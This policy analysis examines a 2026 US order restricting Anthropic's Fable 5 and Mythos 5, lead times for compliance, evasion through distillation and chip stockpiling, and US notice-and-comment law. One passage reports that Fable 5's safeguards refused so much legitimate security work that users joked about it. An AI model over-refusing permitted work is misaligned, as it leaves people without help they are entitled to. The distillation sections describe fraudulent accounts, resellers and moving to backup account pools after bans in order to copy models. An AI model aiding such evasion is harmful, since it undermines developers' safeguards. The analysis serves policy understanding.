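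The government notified Anthropic privately, first by phone and then by letter, and did not announce the order to anyone else. Axios reported it that evening, and Anthropic told its customers as it shut the models down. Bloomberg published the full text on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review. Spencer Fane notes that customers had no say in the restriction or its end.

Anthropic had no lead time counting from the letter and a little over four hours counting from the 1 p.m. call, though on that call it reportedly heard a demand to take the models down rather than notice of the order. The Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei and others talked to officials after learning that the government would impose export rules, so the company knew about the order itself at some point before it arrived. Members of Congress and courts would need to know when the company learned this to establish how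 much warning it had.

The order included no formal compliance period. The models stayed online for hours after it took effect, but there is no sign that the government intended this as a concession. On June 26, two weeks into the restriction, exemptions let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again while the restriction on everyone else continued. This did some of what a compliance period can do, but only after those organisations had already lost access.

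The two sides differ most over whether Anthropic got reasons and a chance to fix the problem, partly because several reasons were circulating. On the phone, officials talked about the jailbreak. In the letter, according to Reuters, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. In Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a person familiar with the matter gave a third reason, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. A company can retrain a classifier to deal with a jailbreak, but it would respond to a suspected intruder differently, such as by searching its logs and closing accounts.

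Even on the officials' account, Anthropic had only 90 minutes to fix the problem. That was enough time, or nearly enough, to switch the models off, but hardly enough to train and test a new safeguard. A voluntary withdrawal would have been just as abrupt for customers as the order was, but Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept working on the models, including on the repair, and the company would not have needed a licence to bring the models back.

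## What a developer must do to comply, and how long it takes

Anthropic switched off two models on the evening it received the June 12 order. The order was only about foreigners, but Anthropic did not reopen Fable 5 to Americans alone in the next 18 days. A developer can shut off a model quickly but needs longer to work out which users may keep access, so the lead time a restriction needs depends mostly on which of the two the government wants. Delaying a release is easier than either, because hardly anyone is using the model yet.

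### Shutting a model down

To stop a model for everyone, a developer's engineers can set the servers to refuse every request for it. Most of the work is finding every route by which requests arrive. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, Anthropic restored it first on its own services: its API platform, the Claude.ai chat product, the coding tool Claude Code and the office-work agent Claude Cowork. The versions sold through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft were to follow "as quickly as possible". According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's policy on retiring old models, Anthropic operates some of the cloud versions itself, but on others, including Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company is in charge and sets its own retirement dates. Stopping a model there presumably means reaching the right engineers at another company, possibly outside working hours.

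A developer can act much faster when no customers are involved. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers OpenAI's internal research, such as training and testing models, but not the service customers use. The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to reach the decision. On June 12, more than four and a half hours passed between the letter and the shutdown, and much of that time probably went on reading the order, ruling out nationality checks, and telling partners and customers.

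Business customers then have to deal with whatever stopped working. Software that calls a withdrawn model gets an error, and that part of the product fails unless its programmers have set up a fallback to another model. Some companies may not know that they depend on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, notes that some software automatically adopts a vendor's latest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm suggests checking model names, aliases (labels that can point to different models over time), fallback settings and the documentation of every vendor whose product might be sending requests to the model.

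Redirecting traffic to another model is usually quick, but finding out whether the replacement works takes much longer. Microsoft can move a customer with reserved capacity to a new model in 20 to 30 minutes without downtime, yet it aims to give such customers about 30 days to try the replacement first, and other customers about 90. Instructions that a company has tuned for one model can produce worse answers from another, and some requests fail outright. Older Claude models let customers change the "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are, but newer ones reject requests that do so. Greenberg Traurig also warns customers to check their contracts, data-handling rules and any sector regulations before they switch. A bank that has validated one model for a task may have to validate its replacement too.

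Both the developer and its customers need to keep records. Greenberg Traurig recommends noting when access stopped and which model, if any, replaced it. The developer must be able to show who used the model before the cut-off. Anthropic was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so in a longer restriction it might have to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete.

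### Sorting users

A selective limit requires the developer to make a decision about each user, often without the information it needs. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the June order, points out that people open an account with an email address and a form that does not ask for their nationality. The developer can estimate users' locations from their internet connections, but a commercial virtual private network (VPN) easily defeats this by routing traffic through another country.

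Business users are even harder to identify. The usage report customers can download from Anthropic breaks down their requests by model and by API key, the code that identifies the customer's account. A single key may carry requests from thousands of the customer's employees, or from members of the public using the customer's product. Anthropic sees only the account, so it would need the customer's help to find out who made each request.

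To limit a model by nationality, a company would have to do roughly the following.

1. Turn the legal category into a question that people can answer. Asking only for someone's country of birth or passport would wrongly exclude lawful permanent residents.
2. Collect answers from individual subscribers and decide how far to check them. Ticking a box takes seconds but anyone can lie, while checking documents is slow and some users will refuse.
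3. Have each business customer identify the staff, contractors and affiliates who may use the model, and block the rest.
4. Find the tools through which foreign staff reach the model indirectly, such as coding environments, shared internal software and automated agents.
5. Do the same inside the developer, including for the engineers who keep the model running.
6. Keep evidence of all this for the regulator.

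The third and fourth steps are likely to take longest, because the developer has to wait for thousands of other organisations, some of them very large. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, is to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries under a partnership with Anthropic. To comply with a limit by nationality, such a firm would have to know the citizenship and immigration status of its staff in the United States, and then find every internal tool that could reach the model.

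How long full compliance would take is uncertain, since no developer has had to finish it. Anthropic went 18 days without a nationality check, but this is weak evidence, because the company may have expected a quick settlement and put its engineers to work on the new classifier instead. Compliance was impossible on the evening of June 12, but R Street's description of it as "completely impossible" is too strong as a general claim. Banks routinely check their customers' identities. The law requiring this does not cover AI companies, as R Street notes, but an AI company could choose to do the same. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, this would still take at least weeks, and probably months.

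Sorting customers is much quicker when the company already records the relevant fact. A limit by country can use developers' existing location blocks, if the government accepts that some people will get round them with a VPN. A limit on new customers is also easy. Microsoft normally closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch, and identifies them by checking whether the subscription has ever deployed that version. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it. A limit by customer type can be just as fast if the company has already approved the customers. By August 2026, OpenAI had two access tiers for vetted security workers, according to its *Changelog*, so a list would already exist if officials wanted to restrict a model to such a group. In June, when no list was ready for this purpose, restoring Mythos 5 to the first set of approved organisations took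 two weeks.

An order that restricts only some users but takes effect immediately therefore tends to cut off everyone. Under the June order, Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it served a foreigner by mistake, but no legal penalty if it cut off an American. Almost any company that couldn't tell the two apart would shut everyone out. An agency that wants a selective result can give the company time to sort its users, or it can base the restriction on information the company already records.

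A government could also let the company shut everyone out at once and readmit people as it verifies them. The June order allowed this in principle, since Anthropic needed no licence to serve Americans. This gives the government its protection on the first day and lets some users return before the company has checked everyone. Those who are easiest to verify, probably the staff of large American companies, would return first, and individual subscribers would wait longest.

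Even perfect sorting of users by nationality would leave a gap because, as R Street notes, nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking the model questions and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. The disruption of imposing a selective limit overnight is harder to justify when the limit achieves less.

### Delaying a release

A delay requires the least work from everyone because no customer's product depends on the model yet. The developer holds back the release, notifies the cloud companies that were preparing to sell the model, and makes sure that any copies already on their machines stay switched off. It also has to decide who keeps early access, including whether outside testers and its own staff do. If the request comes just before launch, the developer could comply in as little as a few hours.

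If the government allows a limited preview instead, as it did with GPT-5.6, the developer also has to choose some customers, get officials to approve them and open the model only to those accounts. This also involves sorting customers, but there are few of them and none has access yet, so a slow check delays a customer's access without cutting off a model it was already using. The time the developer needs then depends mostly on how quickly officials answer.

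The harm from a delay depends on its length. R Street reports that the White House had planned a 90-day window for testing models before release, but cut it to 30 days in the June 2 executive order after industry leaders argued that the longer window would slow American companies relative to China. A delay can also affect customers if the new model is meant to replace an old one. OpenAI now recommends versions of GPT-5.6 to customers of several older models that it will retire in December 2026. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July, so those customers had plenty of time. But if a developer gives 60 days' notice of a retirement and the government holds back the replacement for 30 of them, customers lose half their testing time unless the developer also postpones the retirement.

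### How much notice developers give when they retire a model

Developers often withdraw models, and their notice periods are a useful guide to how long business customers ordinarily need to switch models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes the periods as time to evaluate replacements, test applications and complete the move. The main published policies are listed below.

| Company | Notice before an ordinary retirement | Other terms |
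|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Emails customers on its own API; cloud customers have to check which dates apply to them |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Can move faster for safety or compliance reasons |
| Google Cloud | Announces a date once the next stable version is out | No new users in the last month |
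| Microsoft | At least 60 days for generally available models | Usually sets the date at launch, 18 months ahead; can retire a model early over security or compliance problems |

Anthropic now gives little more than its minimum notice. The six notices it issued between December 2025 and November 2026 allowed 60 to 62 days, whereas users of Claude 2 had six months in 2025. OpenAI gives longer notice. On June 11, 2026, the day before the order against Anthropic, it told developers that it would switch off several versions of GPT-5 and o3 on December 11. As of December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave earliest shutdown dates about a year after release for the stable models it listed. Anthropic similarly says it will not retire Fable 5 before June 9, 2027, but customers first lost access to it three days after launch.

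These periods work better as an upper limit on the time customers need than as a minimum. A developer retiring an old model is in no hurry and wants to keep its customers, so it can give generous notice, and a customer with a strong reason to move can do so much faster. If a business can normally replace a model in 60 days, it is hard to see why a government should have to wait longer for the sake of business continuity. OpenAI's two weeks' notice for previews is a guide to the lower end, but the company advises against relying on previews for business-critical work unless the customer can migrate quickly.

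The policies also don't protect customers against a government order. OpenAI promises only "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance requires a faster retirement, and an order that takes effect immediately leaves no notice to pass on. Officials who want customers to have time have to provide for it in the order itself.

### Who bears the cost of a sudden cut-off

Security teams were among the first to complain in June. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter supporting Anthropic that had more than 100 signatories by SC Media's count. The signatories came from universities and companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, who need AI to find and fix flaws in new and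 decades-old code before adversaries do. They also asked that future enforcement give companies appropriate time to fix problems and go no further than public safety requires.

The signatories also agreed with Anthropic that other models could do the same kind of code review. Defenders could have used those models instead, which weakens the signatories' complaint about defenders. Fable 5 was also a poor tool for much security work. Its safeguards blocked so many requests that, by the signatories' account, security people joked about them on launch day.

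The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more, because Anthropic considers it better at this work than any other model, and the Glasswing partners went without it for at least two weeks. Some partners may have returned to the original Mythos, which the order did not name and which Anthropic had replaced but not yet retired. The harm to defenders was therefore probably real but limited, though it is hard to estimate how many flaws somebody would otherwise have found in those two weeks.

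Small companies that had built their products around the newest model were more exposed. One American legal-software firm with developers in Canada described the harm as "existential" in a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A company suing for relief has reason to describe the harm in strong terms, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. But a firm with a handful of engineers has to stop other work to test a substitute, while a large company that already buys models from several developers may only have to change a setting.

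The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so it was unusually well placed to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. An exemption for government testers would have had very little downside for the US, and it would have been one of the easiest to apply because the developer already knows who the testers are.

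## What companies and customers do with advance warning, and how to weigh it

Advance warning that gives a bank time to move its work to another model gives the same time to anyone who wants to defeat the restriction. They can use it in five main ways, some much faster than others. The times below are rough estimates for someone who has already prepared.

| Tactic | Who can do it | How quickly | What holds it back |
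|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing early | The developer | Hours, if the model is finished | Officials can still shut off a hosted model, but cannot recall published weights |
| Moving weights or hosting abroad | The developer or a cloud partner | Hours to copy the file, much longer to get beyond the reach of US law | US export rules cover the company's servers abroad too |
| Bulk querying for distillation | Rival labs, usually through resellers | Within a day | Usage limits, account bans, safeguards |
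| Stockpiling outputs | Any customer | From the first hour | Customers have to know what they will want to ask |
| Lobbying | Developers, customers, investors, allied governments | Hours to reach officials, days or weeks to change a decision | Officials can refuse |

Releasing a model before a restriction takes effect matters most when its weights are open. A developer that learned on Monday of a restriction due on Friday could publish the weights on Tuesday, and the restriction would come too late. Launching a hosted model early achieves less, because the government can order the developer to take it down, as it did with Fable 5. There is little evidence that developers have rushed out models to get ahead of a restriction, and they have good reason not to, since the same officials may judge their next one.

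Copying weights to another country is quick. A two-terabyte file takes under half an hour over a ten-gigabit connection. But an American company is still bound by American law when its servers are in Singapore, so the copy helps only if somebody outside that law ends up running it. The chip industry's move abroad was slower. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, American makers of chip-making equipment greatly expanded their factories abroad over about five years so that they could keep supplying China without breaking the letter of US law. In December 2024 the government extended its rules to cover equipment made abroad if it contained chips made with American tools. The companies expanded abroad in response to years of tightening rules, and a few days' notice of one order would hardly have changed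 their plans.

Stockpiling a model's outputs is often harmless or even useful. A company that expects to lose a model on Friday might use it on Thursday to check all its code for flaws. An attacker could do the same with other people's code and keep the results. This is probably the worst use of advance warning in a case like the June order, because a list of exploitable flaws is just as dangerous after the shutdown.

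Lobbying is hard to count as evasion, since it is also how officials find out that they have made a mistake, but it can change what a government does. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), the administration did not go ahead because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, also stayed off the list, and CSIS cites an unconfirmed press report that the Japanese government argued forcefully in 2024 against blacklisting it.

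### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the tactic with the best evidence from the AI industry, most of it from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

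Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab with accounts and prompts ready could presumably react just as fast to word of a restriction, so a lead time of several days would give it most of those days to copy the model.

The volumes have grown since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. At that peak rate, a lab could match everything Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February in a little over an hour, and the MiniMax campaign in four or five days. DeepSeek's own volume had risen to 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days. Anthropic says its own research obtained large gains from fewer exchanges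 than these labs collected, so a lab may not need to sustain that rate for long.

Anthropic has reasons to emphasise the problem. It supports export controls, competes with these labs, and made the attributions from its own data. But the US government broadly agrees with it. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

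None of this shows how much extra copying a warning would cause, which is what matters for lead time. Labs that are already querying a model as fast as they can would gain little from a warning, but labs that have been holding back to avoid detection might gain a lot, because they would no longer need to protect accounts that will soon be useless. Resellers also save and sell their customers' exchanges, as Uren explains, so some of the stockpile exists before any warning. He thinks the June order probably would have prevented Chinese distillation of Fable and Mythos, but only because it effectively stopped everyone from using them.

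Several things limit the damage. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that copied models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Safeguards can also deter copying. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Banning accounts is less effective. When Anthropic shut down nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

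By September Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Lead time therefore carries much less risk of copying for a model with a short list of known customers than for one anyone can sign up for. The June order set the same immediate deadline for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although the risks of waiting were different.

### Buying ahead of chip controls

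The best evidence on stockpiling comes from trade controls on computer chips and chipmaking equipment, because governments often announce these controls before they take effect and customs offices record shipments in the meantime.

In May 2020 the US government barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, from making more of them without a licence. TSMC stopped processing new Huawei orders on May 15 (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*). It could still fill the orders it had already taken if it shipped them by mid-September (TechCentral, 2020, *TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions*). Fortune (2020) described this as a 120-day window ending on September 15.

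Cutting off new orders at once was a sensible precaution, but Huawei had reportedly placed a $700 million order in the week before the rule, according to The Financial Express' *Huawei to stockpile more chips as US tightens technology restrictions* (2020). By the September deadline, TSMC had delivered more than 2 million chips for 5G base stations, enough to last Huawei through at least 2021, according to CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020). Huawei reportedly received only about 8.8 million of the 15 million smartphone chips it had ordered, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*.

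These figures come from leaks, but they are consistent with each other. The window almost certainly let Huawei receive chips that an immediate ban would have stopped. It did not cause the stockpiling, which was a response to Huawei's public dispute with Washington. TSMC had begun expanding production of the base-station chip in late 2019, months before the rule. Factory capacity then limited how much Huawei could get, which suggests a longer window would have meant a larger stockpile.

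Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, but the effect of the warning is much harder to judge. Japan's rules took effect on July 23. In June, China imported $804 million of equipment from Japan, 41.6% more than in May but 10.5% less than a year earlier (South China Morning Post, *Chinese chip equipment imports from Japan saw a spike in June*, 2023). By contrast, imports from all countries reached $5 billion in June and July, up 70% on the year (Tom's Hardware, *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*, 2023). Third-quarter imports rose 93% to $8.75 billion, with imports of lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, up nearly fourfold (TechNode, 2023). In October, when the US updated its own controls, imports were $4.3 billion, compared with $2.4 billion a year earlier (Cao, South China Morning Post).

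The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines. China's share of its sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 24% in the second and 46% in the third, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, attributed the rise to a buying spree before "the drawbridge gets pulled up".

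ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, gave a different explanation in the company's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). He said that Chinese customers had placed most of these orders in 2022, and that for two years ASML had been able to supply less than half of what they wanted. When other customers postponed their purchases, ASML had more machines available for China. He estimated that only 10 to 15% of its 2023 shipments to China would have fallen under the new restrictions.

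ASML had an interest in giving this account, but the timing supports it. TechNode reports that equipment takes six months to a year to arrive after it is ordered, so equipment ordered in July would not have arrived by September. But some customers may have ordered in 2022 because they expected controls. Imports of Japanese equipment also grew unusually fast in December, five months after the Japanese deadline, according to the trade paper DIGITIMES. For the whole year, China's imports rose only 14%, to nearly $40 billion, according to TrendForce's *China’s Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024). The warnings probably caused some of the summer surge, but the trade figures can't show how much.

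The evidence is strongest for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS announced controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM that month, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly in total. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million at over $1 billion. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks, their total from all suppliers, are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips. At that ratio, the December shipments would be enough for about 860,000 chips, slightly more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds that they expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

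So much buying in one month is hard to explain without the deadline. But the figure is one research firm's estimate, and Samsung had its own reason to sell because it had won little business from Western makers of AI chips. Formal notice was also only part of the warning. Chinese firms had been increasing their purchases since early 2024, according to Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), which carried a Reuters report. CSIS links the stockpiling to a press leak in late July, but by then it had been going on for months. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make its own HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had only suggested that such equipment was a logical next target.

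A stack of memory still works after the deadline, and so does a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Customers of a hosted model lose access at the deadline and keep only the answers they already have. The chip evidence is therefore a good guide to what would happen if a government announced a date after which nobody could publish or download certain weights, but a poor guide to how bank customers would behave before Fable 5 was shut off.

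### A formula for lead time

A simple calculation can weigh what warning prevents against what it costs. Let U0 be the disruption that notice could prevent if everyone had enough of it. After a lead time of t days, the amount still not prevented is U0·exp(−t/τ). The constant τ (tau) measures how fast people adjust, since every τ days removes about 63% of whatever preventable disruption is left. Each day of waiting also costs h in continuing harm from the AI model and g in leaks and evasion. The total cost is then:

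U0·exp(−t/τ) + (h + g)·t

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile for as long as it prevents more disruption than it costs. At time t, disruption is falling at a rate of (U0/τ)·exp(−t/τ) a day. Setting that equal to h + g and solving for t gives the best lead time:

t = τ·ln(U0 / (τ(h + g)))

If U0/τ is below h + g, even the first moment of waiting does more harm than it prevents, so the best lead time is zero.

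The numbers in the cases below are illustrative, and the units of cost are arbitrary.

| Case | U0 | τ | h + g per day | Best lead time | Cost with no warning | Cost at best lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers switch models, modest danger | 100 | 10 days | 2 | About 16 days | 100 | 52 |
| Customers switch models, serious danger | 100 | 10 days | 51 | Zero | 100 | 100 |
| Orderly full shutdown, serious danger | 20 | 0.1 day | 51 | About 3.3 hours | 20 | 12 |

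The first case might be a model that serves many businesses and has a minor flaw. Sixteen days is well short of the 60 that Anthropic gives when it retires a model, but with these numbers a 60-day warning would cause 120 units of harm, which is worse than no warning. In the second case, one day's warning prevents about 10 units of disruption and causes 51 units of harm.

The last two cases can both apply to the same model on the same day. Customers' need to test a replacement doesn't justify any delay, because they adjust too slowly for a short delay to help them much. But a delay of a few hours is worthwhile, because it gives enough time to warn customers, let running jobs finish and reach the engineers at the cloud companies. An official facing a serious danger could therefore order a full shutdown by the evening. Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes by phone on June 12, though the letter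 that followed allowed no time. In this example, 90 minutes would capture about three quarters of the available saving, so the demand for speed was not in itself unreasonable if the danger was as great as officials believed.

The lead time doesn't need to be exact, and getting the right order of magnitude matters much more. In the shutdown case, any lead time from 90 minutes to six hours gives a loss between 12 and about 14.4, compared with 20 for no warning.

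Customers who adjust very slowly should not always get more time. In the first case, raising τ from 10 days to 20 lengthens the best lead time only from 16 days to 18, and raising τ to 50 days cuts it to zero, because each day of waiting then prevents so little. The best lead time is never more than about 0.37·U0/(h + g) for any τ, so an official who has no idea how fast customers can adjust can still use this limit. With U0 at 100, the limit is about 18 days when waiting costs 2 a day, and about 17 hours when waiting costs 51.

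Estimating h is the hardest part, because h should count only the harm that people could not do as easily with another model. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, h was close to zero in June, but if David Sacks was right about cyber weapons, it was very large. Much of the dispute over how much notice Anthropic deserved was about the size of h.

Interim safeguards, such as closing sign-ups and capping each account's usage, make waiting less harmful. In the first case, halving h + g justifies another week of warning. Telling the developer a few days before anyone else also keeps g down, if the news does not leak.

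### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that evasion does the same amount of harm each day, but the evidence suggests much of it comes in a burst. MiniMax moved within a day, and Samsung's customers bought most of its HBM in a month. If people start stockpiling as soon as they hear of a restriction, even a short warning adds a fixed amount of harm to the daily amount. In the first case notice saves 48, so it is still worthwhile if the burst does less harm than that. With open weights the burst can do far more, because one download is enough to evade the restriction, so it is safer not to notify the public. Agencies make a similar argument in court when they skip public notice of a rule.

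The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that the government is wrong about the danger. A company with time to respond may persuade officials to drop the restriction, which avoids all the disruption, including the part that no amount of notice would have prevented. This makes lead time more valuable, especially when officials are acting on a report from a single competitor or customer.

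Uncertainty about h can favor either restricting a model at once or testing the flaw first. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that a flaw does 1 unit of harm a day and a one-in-ten chance that it does 500. The average is about 51, as in the second case, so under the formula customers get no time to switch, even though the flaw is probably trivial. Restricting the model at once may be the right precaution, but testing first is often better. If testers could settle the question in two hours, waiting for them would allow about 4 units of harm on average, and nine times out of ten the restriction would prove unnecessary. Officials who fear the worst outcome more than the average suggests would find this argument for waiting weaker. Officials could also shut the model off during the tests. Customers would then lose a few hours of access, and the shutdown would make sense only if officials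 committed themselves to turning the model back on.

The amount of notice a government gives in one case also affects future cases. Frequent overnight restrictions would remove the predictability the senators wanted and lead customers to pay for a second supplier they would not otherwise need. But if a government always gives 30 days' notice, people learn to use that time to evade the next restriction. Patel and colleagues say Chinese companies were able to buy so much in advance partly because US chip controls come out on an announced schedule and are usually easy to anticipate.

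## When US law lets an agency skip notice: the good-cause exception

An agency that has watched buyers rush to purchase before a deadline, as Chinese firms did with high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, will be tempted to give no warning next time. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets an agency issue a rule without warning if it has "good cause", a phrase courts have been interpreting since 1946 in cases about football tickets, gas pipelines, diesel engines and airline pilots. In most of these cases, the agency argued either that a warning would set off the harm the rule was meant to prevent or that there was no time to give one. Officials would make the same arguments about a frontier model.

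### The default and the exceptions

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2014) sets out the ordinary process of proposal, comment and a 30-day wait. The proposal must give the rule's terms or at least describe its subject, and the U.S. Code (2023) also requires the agency to post a plain-language summary of up to 100 words online. The agency must then consider the comments and briefly explain the final rule. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period, so an agency in a hurry could try a short one.

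Several exceptions apply whether or not there is urgency. An agency can issue guidance, policy statements and rules about its own procedures without inviting comment, because none of these binds the public. Congress can also exempt a whole field, as it largely did for export controls. Section 553 does not apply to rules involving a military or foreign affairs function.

Officials might well claim the foreign-affairs exclusion for a rule about foreign users of AI. But almost any rule about a product sold worldwide touches foreign affairs, and judges do not always agree that the exclusion applies. In 2020 a federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled against an interim asylum rule, holding that neither this exclusion nor good cause excused the missing comment period. In *E. Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Garland*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld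 an order blocking the same rule on other grounds and did not decide the notice question. A rule that kept a model from foreign armies would have a much better claim to the exclusion than one that also stopped American companies from using it.

Another exception, suited to an industry with very few companies, lets an agency skip publishing a proposal if it names everyone subject to the rule and either serves them personally or can show that they have actual notice. The Commerce Department could deliver a draft to five developers in an afternoon. But the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, said in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012) that such notice has to be as informative as a published proposal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had collected information from the companies without showing them a draft or asking whether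 the rule was justified, which the court found far too little. A phone call like the one Anthropic received on June 12 would fail for the same reason. Customers might never see the draft, because the rule would not bind them.

Under the good-cause exception, an agency can skip comment on a rule about any subject if it finds the process "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publishes that finding, with brief reasons, in the rule. "Unnecessary" covers minor or technical changes that hardly anyone cares about, so it would never cover a pause on frontier models. Comment is "impracticable" when waiting for it would stop the agency from doing its job in time. It is "contrary to the public interest" when asking for comment would do harm, for example by letting people evade the rule.

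Agencies often cite these last two grounds together, and courts rarely separate them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). The D.C. Circuit did separate them in *Mack Trucks*. EPA had argued that skipping comment posed no risk to the public, but the court said the agency instead had to show that giving notice would be harmful.

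To skip the 30-day wait as well, an agency needs a separate finding of good cause. Some courts apply a looser test to this finding, weighing the need for immediate effect against the fairness of giving people a reasonable time to prepare. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit held that an agency had good cause to skip the 30-day wait but not public comment. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts usually strike down a rule that wrongly skipped comment, but two courts have dealt with a missing 30-day wait by suspending the rule for 30 days and then letting it stand.

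### When the warning sets off the harm

Agencies have won most easily in cases about price controls. On August 15, 1971, President Nixon froze prices, rents and wages for 90 days. The Atlanta Falcons, a football team, had announced higher ticket prices in January and had sold 41,590 season tickets by the end of June. Five of their home games fell within the freeze. In *DeRieux v. Five Smiths, Inc.* (1974), the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court for price-control cases, ruled that the increases broke the freeze and that the team had to refund them, $407,912 in all. The court accepted the lack of notice because announcing a freeze in advance could have led to a "massive rush to raise prices". The Falcons had not rushed, since they had set their prices seven months earlier, but the court's argument was about sellers in general.

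The same court accepted similar predictions about oil. Producers who knew a price rise was coming might hold back crude until it arrived, and refiners who knew a rule was coming might sign long contracts first to avoid it. The court let the government act on its judgement of how sellers would behave.

Even so, price controllers could not always skip notice. In *Tasty Baking Co. v. Cost of Living Council*, the court rejected orders against a bakery because the orders relied on rules issued without proper notice several months after the second phase of controls began. By then an agency could hardly argue that it needed surprise. In *Consumers Union of the United States, Inc. v. Zarb*, the trial court declared an interim price rule for unleaded gasoline invalid for lack of notice and comment. The rule had lasted less than six weeks in 1974, and the appeals court left the ruling in place.

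The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made much the same argument about evasion and lost. In 1990 it ordered gas companies to notify it 30 days before they replaced pipelines or built certain new ones. It skipped comment because it feared that companies would rush to build before a final rule, damaging the environment. Each notice took only about four hours of paperwork, but the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company v. FERC* (1992).

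The court was willing to rely on an agency's forecast if the agency explained the basis for it. FERC had cited only one case of a company doing damage, under regulations that had been in force for about 13 and 40 years. Its lawyer told the court that the agency had plenty of other experience to draw on, but the court would not count examples that FERC had not cited. The court also distinguished the price cases, because a seller can change a price very quickly, while companies plan construction well in advance. The episode also showed the value of comments, since FERC had needed to clarify the rule after companies pointed out that strict compliance could interrupt pipeline repairs.

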